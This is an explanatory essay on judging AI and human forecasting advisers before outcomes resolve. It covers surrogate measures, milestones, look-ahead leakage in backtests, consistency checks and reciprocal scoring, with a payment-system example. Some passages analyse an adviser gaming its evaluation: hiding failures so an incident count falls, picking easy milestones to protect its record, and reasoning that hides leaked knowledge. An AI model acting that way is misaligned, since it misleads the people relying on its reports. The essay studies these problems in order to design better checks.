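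Suppose the rebuild also ties the company to a single supplier, which later raises its prices and neglects the software. If this lock-in lowers the chance of success by 15 points, the true effect of rebuilding is 12 − 15 = −3 points. The company would lose $300,000 in expected value on top of the extra $600,000. The incident count was accurate and the adviser may have forecast it perfectly, but lock-in does none of its damage through incidents in the first six months.

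The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. First, nothing unrecorded influences both who got the option and how they fared, which assigning the option by coin flip ensures. Second, Prentice's condition holds, which it doesn't when there is lock-in. Third, the past cases are comparable, meaning that the same early measurements and starting conditions imply the same outcomes in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues prove that these assumptions can't be tested with data of this kind, because no case has a record of both whether the option was given and the final outcome.

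More early measurements make Prentice's condition more plausible. If past records showed how dependent each firm was on one supplier, the index could include that and might give −3. But someone has to think of measuring it. The company can also calculate how large an overlooked effect would have to be to reverse the decision. Rebuilding has to add at least six points to be worth $600,000, so an overlooked harm of more than six points would reverse it. The company should ask the adviser for a separate forecast of lock-in before relying on the incident count.

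### How surrogates did in long experiments

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a trial of job assistance for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which began in the late 1980s. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside the later results and tried to predict this average from the early ones, using 13,725 people at three other sites as the past cases. They compared the index, based on employment, earnings and welfare receipt, with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far would continue.

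| Quarters of early data | Average employment effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the simple method overestimated it for years. With six quarters of data, the index was close to the nine-year result.

Six quarters looks like the right amount only in hindsight, and someone who had stopped after three would have underestimated the effect by a third. The other sites also failed a test of comparability, because people in Riverside had slightly lower long-term employment than people elsewhere with the same early records. When Athey and colleagues dropped Prentice's condition but kept the other assumptions, six quarters of data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. They recommend building a public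 library of indices that have predicted long-term results in several studies, so that the next job programme could use one of them.

Online companies have tested surrogates on many more decisions, though over shorter periods. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared an index based on the first 14 days of 200 Netflix experiments with the results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but most changes had no significant effect, so always predicting no significant effect would usually have been right too. Of the changes that the index would have led Netflix to launch, 79% also passed at 63 days. The index identified only 65% of the changes that passed at 63 days, but it would not have led Netflix to launch any that turned out to be significantly harmful.

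Zhang and colleagues argue that the faster test is still better for Netflix. Netflix would need about 50% more experiments to find as many good changes, but it could run up to four times as many if tests lasted two weeks instead of two months. A company that rebuilds its payment system once can't make up for a missed opportunity by running more experiments.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought the early and long-term effects of a change rarely go in opposite directions. In the known exceptions, lower-quality material held people's attention at first and eventually drove them away. When Facebook removed measures against clickbait and similar content for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years.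 After YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% at three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that little systematic public evidence supports the specialists' view. Companies tend to stop experiments that start badly, so they rarely learn whether those experiments would have ended well. The Netflix and Riverside studies also used early measurements of the final outcome itself (early viewing to predict later viewing, early employment to predict later employment). Sigerson and colleagues say that such a measure is often hard to improve on, but that it may perform poorly when the outcome is a rare event or when the change to the product is radical, as it is when a payment system is rebuilt.

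The link between early and late effects is hard to learn from the principal's own experiments, because chance differences between groups can affect both. If one group in a small trial happens to get more loyal customers, it will do better both early and late, even if the treatment does nothing. An analyst comparing many such trials would find that early gains go with later ones, although no treatment had worked. One remedy is to split each trial's participants randomly in two and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance difference can't affect both.

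### When drugs improved the measurement and killed patients

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from heart medicine. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that belief. The researchers first gave patients the drugs, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to either a drug that had worked for them or a placebo. According to the trial's 1991 report on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients taking them (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Deaths from abnormal heart rhythms made up most of the difference, with 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

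Extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs also did harm that couldn't be detected by counting extra beats, just as supplier lock-in does harm that doesn't appear in early incidents. An adviser that forecast the drugs' effect on extra beats would have had an excellent track record on these patients while recommending a treatment that more than doubled their risk of death.

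### Why optimising a surrogate spoils it

A surrogate becomes less reliable once people use it to choose between options. In past data, the early measurement and the outcome moved together when people were mostly trying to improve the outcome. People who try to improve the measurement instead will find ways to do so without affecting the outcome. One participant at the workshop gave the example of a platform that discovers a link between user activity on day 7 and day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity on day 60.

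A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose new designs for a payment system can lower the incident count by preventing failures or by hiding them, for example through automatic restarts that never reach the log. Each failure prevented per month adds five points to the chance of lasting success, and hiding one adds nothing. Among past designs, the number prevented varied with a standard deviation of 1 and the number hidden with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the share of a measured improvement that is real is, on average,

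1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 80%

Each incident that disappears from the count is therefore worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, which matches the company's past data. Suppose the company then pays its adviser for reducing the count. The adviser explores many more ways of hiding failures, and the standard deviation for hiding rises to 2. The real share falls to 1/(1 + 4) = 20%, so each incident is worth only one point. When the count falls by three, the index still predicts a gain of 12 points, but the average gain is three, too little to justify rebuilding.

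Comparing more designs makes this worse even if nobody intends to cheat, because hiding is likely to account for more of the best early result out of a hundred than of an ordinary design's result. CAST was similar in that doctors used the drugs because they suppressed extra beats.

Optimising can still work with a well-chosen index. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used early results to decide which customers to target. A policy aimed directly at revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform existing practice, but one based on a surrogate index for 18-month revenue did better. Athey and colleagues also recommend using several measurements rather than one, because a misleading advertisement can attract clicks but is less likely to keep people on the website.

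Scoring an adviser's forecasts of the incident count is also safer than rewarding it for a low count, because a proper score gives the adviser no incentive to make the number fall. The company could keep part of its system on the old design for three years and check whether the early measurement still predicts the result. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

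### Choosing a milestone that would change the forecast

A milestone needn't carry the whole effect of an option. It only has to be more likely if the project will succeed than if it will fail. Suppose the adviser gives the rebuild a 50% chance of lasting success and the patch 25%. One possible milestone is that the new system handles all live payments by 30 June 2027. The adviser estimates that 90% of rebuilds that eventually succeed would reach it, compared with 40% of those that fail. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of success after reaching it is

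(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 = 69%

If the project misses the date, the chance falls to 0.05/0.35 = 14%. That is below the 25% for patching, so the company should consider returning to the old system if it still can.

The two results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original forecast. The project has a 65% chance of reaching the milestone, and 0.65 × 69% + 0.35 × 14% is 50% after rounding. If an adviser's figures don't satisfy this, they are inconsistent.

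A second possible milestone is signing the supplier's contract by 31 March. If 98% of successful rebuilds and 95% of failed ones reach this milestone, signing raises the chance of success only from 50% to 51%. Missing the date would lower it to 29%, but few rebuilds miss it. On average, the first milestone removes about 21% of the uncertainty about success, measured in bits, and the second removes about 0.5%.

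Some final outcomes accumulate, so the total so far can serve as a milestone. *AI Forecasting Evaluation* gives the example of a forecast, made on 1 September, that there will be 15,000 flu cases by the end of the year. If there are 10,000 cases in September alone, the forecast was almost certainly too low, and this is apparent by the end of the month. But this works for only a small fraction of questions, and someone usually has to design the early check for each one by hand.

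A correct milestone forecast is only partial evidence for the advice. If the rebuild goes live on time, that helps to test the adviser's 65% forecast of that milestone, but not its claim that going live on time raises the chance of success to 69%. To test that claim, the company has to wait for the final outcome or look at earlier projects that reached the same milestone.

### Milestones for a question about 2100

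The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find good milestones for a much more distant outcome, human extinction caused by AI by 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome. The interviewers asked each participant to estimate the risk, name events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that estimate, and give a new estimate for the case where each event happened. Staff turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria.

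Eight superforecasters gave quick judgements on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and then more careful ones on a short list. McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by how much of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer to each would remove on average, the same measure that gives 21% and 0.5% for the payment milestones. A question scores well only if its answer is in real doubt and would change the forecaster's mind about extinction.

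The comparison set was the AI questions that attracted the most users on Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best of these interview questions, on whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of things like voting, their bank accounts or free movement, scored 3.55%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Another interview question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective, scored 6.34%.

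Even the best milestones would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the popular questions had attracted users for other reasons and most of the interview questions had survived a screening in which the same eight superforecasters took part. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from the answer, and the score for the leading 2030 question depended heavily on one person's strong opinion. The screening was not very reliable either. A separate group of experts ranked a question about AI systems making purchases on their own second among the 2030 questions, although it had been chosen randomly from the lower half of the list.

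The scores also show what people say would change their minds, not which events predict extinction. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and said they would raise it about 13-fold if AI systems shut people out of public life in that way. The experts started at 17% and said they would roughly double it. Neither group has a track record on comparable cases that could show which reaction is right. A serious accident might also lead governments to take precautions, which would lower the risk it was supposed to signal.

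Researchers can at least check whether forecasters react as they said they would. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public set of questions, asks for the chance of extinction, the chance of each of four leading milestones, and the chance of extinction if each milestone does or doesn't happen. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up from 2030, when the first questions resolve. If a forecaster said they would change their estimate and then found a reason not to, that would be evidence about their judgement 70 years before the extinction question resolves.

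### An adviser that picks its own tests

Whoever chooses the milestones has a lot of influence over the result. McCaslin and colleagues found their experts through recommendations from funders and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 thought the chance of extinction was above 10%. The experts tended to prefer milestones about AI capabilities and whether developers had succeeded in making AI systems safe, while the sceptical superforecasters preferred concrete harms. The groups were small, so the difference is only suggestive, but a list from either group alone might leave out the events that would persuade the other.

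An adviser with a reputation to protect has a stronger reason to choose a poor stand-in. If the company lets it pick, it may prefer to forecast the contract signing rather than the live launch. The contract would probably be signed whether or not the rebuild was a good idea, and an honest 96.5% forecast of the signing has a better expected Brier score (0.034) than an honest 65% forecast of the launch (0.23). The company would see an accurate forecast and a project on schedule, but would learn almost nothing about whether it had made the right decision.

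The company can ask the adviser how often the milestone would occur if the project were going to fail. The adviser might claim that only half of failing projects sign on time, which would make signing seem to raise the chance of success from 50% to 66%. But if 98% of successful projects sign on time, the adviser must then also forecast a 74% chance of signing, since 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 50% = 74%. If the true chance is 96.5%, the exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by about 0.05. Records of failed projects would be a more direct check.

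It works better if someone who doubts the advice proposes the milestones and the adviser forecasts them. McCaslin and colleagues used a second measure, the value of discrimination, to find questions whose answers should reduce the disagreement between two forecasters. The engineers who prefer patching might propose that an independent team can restore the new system from backup within an hour, or that a second supplier offers to maintain it at a fixed price. The lack of such an offer would reveal the lock-in that the incident count didn't measure.

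Even a well-chosen milestone can become a worse predictor of success once people's jobs depend on reaching it. If the managers will cancel the rebuild unless it goes live by 30 June, its engineers may skip tests to meet the date. Suppose that 80% of failing projects now reach the milestone, instead of 40%. Going live on time would then raise the chance of success only to 0.45/0.85 = 53%. A company still using the original figures would put it at 69%.

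## Can a forecaster be tested without waiting for the outcome?

Even a milestone can take months, and the payment company may have to choose an adviser this week. The company can get some evidence immediately by asking the adviser to forecast events that have already happened, or by checking whether the adviser's forecasts contradict each other. Researchers have also begun training models only on old text, which could in principle show how well a model forecasts decades ahead.

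### Testing on the past

In a test on past events, a model is told to treat an earlier date as today and forecast events that have since resolved. The company could ask about 500 public software projects that finished last year and have a score the same day. The score is meaningful only if no information from after the earlier date reaches the model. If later information does reach it, which researchers call look-ahead leakage, the model can score well by remembering or reading the answer.

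Training data is the most direct source of leakage, and telling a model to ignore what it has learned doesn't stop the leakage. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 had resolved before any model's training data ended, and the rest resolved after all the models' data ended. Models that had set their knowledge aside would have done about equally well on both groups, but the instruction removed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores. It removed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, where events get more coverage.

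The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions about the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that quarter, did better than GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September (0.136 against 0.204, where lower is better). On questions whose answers were too recent to be in either model's training data, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21).

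Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the leak. Models trained to reason at length kept their written reasoning free of later events 98.8% of the time, yet they had a larger gap than the other models. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting the reasoning into claims, dating each one, and building the forecast only from claims that pass the date check. This keeps out leaked facts, but the model that weighs the remaining claims may still have learned the outcome in training.

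### Search results and questions chosen with hindsight

A forecaster tested on questions that have already resolved can find the answers if it searches the web. Testers usually restrict the search to pages from before the date on which the forecast is supposedly made, but El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, found that these filters often fail. They searched for evidence on 393 resolved Metaculus questions and had a language model grade how much the pages revealed. With Google's filter, at least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions, and at least one gave strong evidence of it for 71%. DuckDuckGo's figures were worse, at 55% and 81%.

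Some of these pages had changed since their original date. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, included North Korean launches up to 2023. A 2016 article's list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission could also reveal the answer, as when a timeline of US–Iran conflict up to 2025 listed no war.

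El Lahib and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. It scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with leaky ones (lower is better). These were the worst-affected questions, so leakage would improve the average on a whole test by less. If it helped this much on the 41% of questions with a revealed answer and not at all on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.055. That is more than three times superforecasters' 0.017-point lead over AI systems in early 2026.

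Even if testers discard pages that mention later events, today's search engine can still hint at those events through the old pages it ranks highly. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results concerned American politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A simple word search of a frozen archive would avoid this problem, but it might find less of the evidence a forecaster needs.

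The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model without a search tool. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a birthday she would have reached in 2026. If a tester in 2025 uses only resolved questions, this one can be in the test only because she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. To prevent it, testers should use only questions that would have resolved by the test date whichever answer was correct.

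Questions written from news articles after the event have a different flaw. They can hint at their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask that beforehand. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from this dataset and gave it no news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They argue that this leakage makes AI forecasters' good results hard to trust, but they don't claim to have proved that it explains those results.

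### The shrinking window

Testers can avoid most of the leakage from training by using only events from after a model's training data ended. Developers state that date, but the data may include later events. GPT-4o gave October 2023 as the limit of its knowledge, but when Paleka and colleagues told it the limit was November, it correctly dated a meeting that month between Presidents Biden and Xi. The date may have been a guess, because newspapers in October had already discussed a visit. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date or using only events from after the model's release.

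With a new model, the gap between the end of its training data and the start of the test period can only be short. The test period in *Forecast-Dojo* begins on 1 March 2026, two weeks after the stated end of GPT-5.6 Sol's training data. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) leaves a gap of at least 19 months, which is possible only with models whose training data ended at least that long ago.

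Testing a model on events from before its training data ended would provide many more questions, but it may measure a different ability. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) found that models failed on such scientific events mainly because they lacked knowledge that researchers could supply. On later events, they often failed even when given the relevant earlier findings.

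The window also limits the forecast horizons a test can cover. If a model's training data ended eight months ago, a clean test can only cover forecasts up to eight months ahead, so it can't show how well the model predicts the state of a payment system in three years.

The company's private records partly solve this problem. An outside developer is unlikely to have trained a model on them, so the company could give its adviser internal documents from January 2023 and ask which systems would still be working well three years later. The test should include every system from that time, not just the ones people remember. The company might have only a few dozen cases, and the adviser's training data might include related public news, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, but it is unlikely to include the outcomes themselves.

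### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

A model trained only on text from before 1931 could forecast events in 1955 without having read about them, and testers could score its forecasts today. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, with 13 billion parameters. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text published between 1700 and 1913. Other researchers have made models with cut-offs between 1913 and 1946, and small models for financial research with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024.

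Neither talkie nor TypewriterLM comes with scored forecasts. The nearest result is a measure of surprise, which Levine and colleagues calculated from how improbable talkie rated the wording of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But an unfamiliar word such as "transistor" could make a description surprising even if the model would have predicted a similar invention, and the measure doesn't give the probability that an event will happen by a given date. Luo and colleagues mention forecasting as a possible future use for their model.

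The cut-offs are good but imperfect. One version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 historical events and counted how many each model could describe without merely repeating the question.

| Model | Events before its cut-off | Events after its cut-off |
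|---|---|---|
| talkie (1930), chat version | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913), chat version trained on more examples | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900), chat version | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column partly reflect poor recall. TypewriterLM could describe only 20.3% of the events from before its cut-off. If it can describe the same share of leaked events, its training text may cover about 3% of later events (0.6/20.3). Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to library records that date a journal by its first volume. A series that began before 1913 could therefore add much later volumes to the training text, including the source of the model's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

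Models trained only on historical text are also much weaker than a current adviser. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the years from 1831 to 1930. The historical models did best when they were tested on the probability they gave to good answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. This is more encouraging for using them to produce probabilities than for using them to give advice.

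A good result would still be limited evidence. Any 25-year forecasts made in 1913 would depend heavily on the First World War, so hundreds of them could succeed or fail together, and the years from 1900 to 2025 contain only five non-overlapping 25-year periods. The test would also measure the skill of a model trained on old text, so the company would have to assume that its own adviser is equally skilled.

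### Catching an adviser in a contradiction

Consistency checks don't need an outcome, so the company can use them on forecasts about 2029 and on the option it rejects. Suppose the adviser gives a 60% chance that the rebuild will meet its target and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it will miss. The adviser should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the rebuild meets its target and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it misses. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the adviser would spend $1.10 to get $1 and lose 10 cents either way.

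Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea, known as arbitrage, into a measure that covers many kinds of contradiction. It is the largest gain in total log score that someone could guarantee by replacing the adviser's forecasts with consistent ones. If the adviser gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the measure is

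Violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

For forecasts of 60% and 50%, the violation is about 0.01. The best replacements, about 55% and 45%, beat the adviser's total log score by 0.01 whether or not the rebuild meets its target. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but their violation is 0.057 because the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

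The paper uses ten checks. One requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, to equal the chance that both happen. Another requires the forecasts after hitting or missing a milestone to average to the original forecast. Models at the time often failed these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini had a violation of at least 0.01 on 58% of the negation checks built from prediction-platform questions.

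Paleka and colleagues then compared violations with Brier scores on questions that resolved in mid-2024. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A, B given A, and both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did best, which is promising because advice depends on conditional forecasts. But there were only 14 forecasters in the first column and 12 in the second, and several were the same model with different instructions. With 12 forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8. Models that are better at one task also tend to be better at others, so the correlations may partly reflect general ability. Error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of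 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below those for the ten checks together.

A consistent forecaster can still be wrong. One that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check even if it knows nothing. The conditional check would catch it, because it would give two events a 50% chance of both happening when its other answers imply 25%. But that check wouldn't catch an adviser with a coherent but mistaken theory. Suppose the adviser gives an 80% chance that engineers will replace the old database on time, a 60% chance of lasting success if they do, and a 48% chance of both. These figures are consistent, since 60% of 80% is 48%. But if the database was never the main cause of the outages, the 60% might really be 30%, which would make the chance of both 24%.

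Making forecasts more consistent with each other doesn't necessarily improve them. Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's answers to related questions to remove one kind of contradiction. This reduced that kind, but it didn't reliably reduce other kinds or make the forecasts more accurate. Training a model to pass consistency checks could therefore make the checks less useful as a test. The paper also includes 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will help show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years.

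### Forecasts over 25 years

There is little good evidence on long-range forecasting, even by people. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found past forecasting exercises hard to learn from, partly because forecasters often worded their predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge them later.

The best evidence comes from *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts forecast which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie, subjects chosen because they seldom change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

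*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports how well specialists and generalists separated cases where the event happened from cases where it didn't. Their score is the chance that, given one case of each kind, a forecaster assigned a higher probability to the one where the event happened. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, and the specialists' lead grew with the length of the forecast. Border changes were harder to forecast, and even the easiest task, which looked only five years ahead, had a score of 0.86.

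The paper suggests that these impressive scores reflect both unusually good forecasters and questions that were probably easier than those in other tournaments. To see how much easy questions can help, suppose five of 100 countries acquire nuclear weapons, and all five are on a list of 20 obvious candidates. A forecaster who knows only the list, and gives every country on it the same probability, would score 0.92.

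The measure also doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low. A forecaster who divided every estimate by ten would get the same score, but a principal comparing those estimates with a flip point could make the wrong choice. And the experts were predicting what would happen, while an adviser has to predict how a decision would change it.

An AI system's good short-range results may be a poor guide to its long-range ones. In Freeciv, more capable models did worse than others on long-range numerical forecasts but better at the shortest horizon, where Merrill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between capability and forecast quality.

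Small errors also grow with time. Suppose a supplier has a 6% chance of abandoning its payment software each year, and an adviser puts it at 3%. The adviser would estimate a 97% chance that the software survives one year, when the true chance is 94%. Over three years the estimate would be 91% against a true 83%, and over 25 years it would be 47% against 21%. On one-year questions, it would take about 1,000 independent cases for a correct forecast of 6% to outscore the adviser's 3% by two standard errors. An adviser could therefore have a good short-term record and still be badly wrong about the distant future, even if the yearly risk never changed.

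## What if no event will ever settle the question?

No event by 2029 will show whether rebuilding the payment system was a wise decision given what the company knew in 2026, because luck also affects how a plan turns out. Events also won't show whether the adviser's argument was sound, or what patching would have achieved. The company can still ask for forecasts on such questions if it uses a judge's verdict in place of an event. It names a judge who will know more than the company does now, or who will work on the question for longer, and the adviser states the probability that this judge will call the plan sound. The company then scores the forecast against the verdict with a proper scoring rule.

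### Reviewing one recommendation in twenty

Good judges are expensive. Suppose the adviser makes 200 recommendations a year, and a thorough review of one by outside engineers costs $10,000. Reviewing them all would cost $2 million. Instead, the adviser forecasts the verdict on all 200, and the company then draws one in twenty at random and pays for those reviews:

200 × 1/20 × $10,000 = $100,000

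That comes to $500 per recommendation, and the company gets a forecast of an expert review for every one.

The adviser doesn't know which recommendations the company will draw for review, so it has the same reason to be honest about each. Its expected score on any one is a twentieth of what it would be if a review were certain, but multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change which forecast does best. A proper score therefore still rewards honesty when verification is possible but not certain. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 schemes for rewarding reports that nobody can check, makes the same point.

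A small chance of review weakens the adviser's incentive to work hard. Suppose the company pays by the Brier score at $1,000 a point, and $50 worth of research would improve the adviser's expected score by 0.05. If a review were certain, the research would just cover its cost. With a one in twenty chance of review, it would add only $2.50 to the adviser's expected pay. The company would have to pay $20,000 a point to restore the incentive. Its expected total payment would stay the same, but each payment would be riskier.

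The random draw of recommendations for review must not depend on the forecast. If the company reviewed only recommendations with less than a 60% chance of approval, an unsure adviser could avoid grading by saying 61%. Reviewing only a sample also slows down learning about the adviser. Telling an honest 25% from a false 10% takes about 130 verdicts, or 13 years at ten reviews a year.

### Predicting a researcher's conclusions

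The forum report *part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial of this method. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of industrialisation in Western Europe, such as that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than the continent's did, and added one about the book's overall reliability. Nineteen forecasters, recruited through a mailing list, predicted what she would conclude about each claim if she researched it for about 45 minutes. She then drew claims at random and judged eight in six hours.

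The average of the forecasts scored about −0.5 on the organisers' version of the log score, roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that happened. Van Nostrand's own guesses, made after three minutes per claim, scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. A later group of online crowdworkers did about as badly as she did, although they worked under several disadvantages.

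The organisers estimated that the nineteen forecasters cost 20% more per claim than Van Nostrand herself and provided about 73% as much information per dollar as she did. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions, so a smaller group might have been better value. But forecasters in two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, had predicted her conclusions poorly. Because Van Nostrand judged most of the claims, the trial can't show how hard forecasters would work if their forecasts had only a one in twenty chance of being graded.

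Van Nostrand's verdicts remained consistent after she spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later. However, she had read the forecasters' sources before ruling, with the forecasters' opinions removed, and this may have moved her conclusions closer to their predictions.

Future AI systems might be much cheaper judges. Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, has proposed a system in which an AI or a person recommends a strategy today, and in ten years the most trusted AI evaluator rates it on a numerical scale. The rating could instead wait until an AI system meets an agreed standard of trust. In the meantime, forecasting systems would predict the rating, so people could use the prediction straight away.

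Such an evaluator, with ten more years of knowledge, might be able to rate all 200 of the company's recommendations. The company would have to specify whether the evaluator should judge a plan by what was knowable in 2026 or by how things turned out, since judging by outcomes would reward luck. The company would also have no record of how well anyone predicts these ratings until the first ones arrived. It could start a record sooner by asking the adviser to predict how next year's best model will rate the plans, though that model would be a less capable judge.

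### Forecasters who grade each other

A group of forecasters can also serve as the judge. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team and earns more the closer the prediction is:

Penalty = (own forecast − other team's median)²

The company could use this to estimate the chance that patching would have met the reliability target, even if it rebuilds and nobody ever finds out.

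A forecaster does best by reporting the median she expects from the other team. This matches her honest estimate if she thinks the other team is trying to find the truth, has no particular bias and is about as well informed as she is.

Everyone could also get a good score by settling on the same low-effort answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three agree. Answering zero takes no work, 100 million takes a quick search, and 500 million takes serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them can gain by changing her answer. But suppose all three know that one of them always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same figure. Then only 500 million can win, and the other two will do the modelling too if the prize is large enough.

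A forecaster may also ignore something she knows, such as a fact from an untranslated article, because she expects the other team to have missed it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is optimistic, because whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median, and the chances aren't independent if nobody on the team reads the language.

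Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that did resolve. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases and oil prices, and randomly assigned them to compete for different prizes. A panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. In the table, lower scores are better, and zero is the mean error of the group that was offered no reward for accuracy.

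| What the prize rewarded | Median error, best estimates | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (winners drawn at random) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Closeness to the outcome (superforecasters) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People rewarded for matching the superforecasters gave best estimates as accurate as those of people rewarded for matching the outcome (p = 0.40). On the full range of estimates, rewarding people for matching the outcome worked slightly better (p = 0.03). Lehmann points out that this was not quite reciprocal scoring, because participants predicted the estimates of a separate panel of experts whose own prizes depended on real outcomes. The result therefore supports forecasting the verdict of a better judge more than having two equal groups grade each other.

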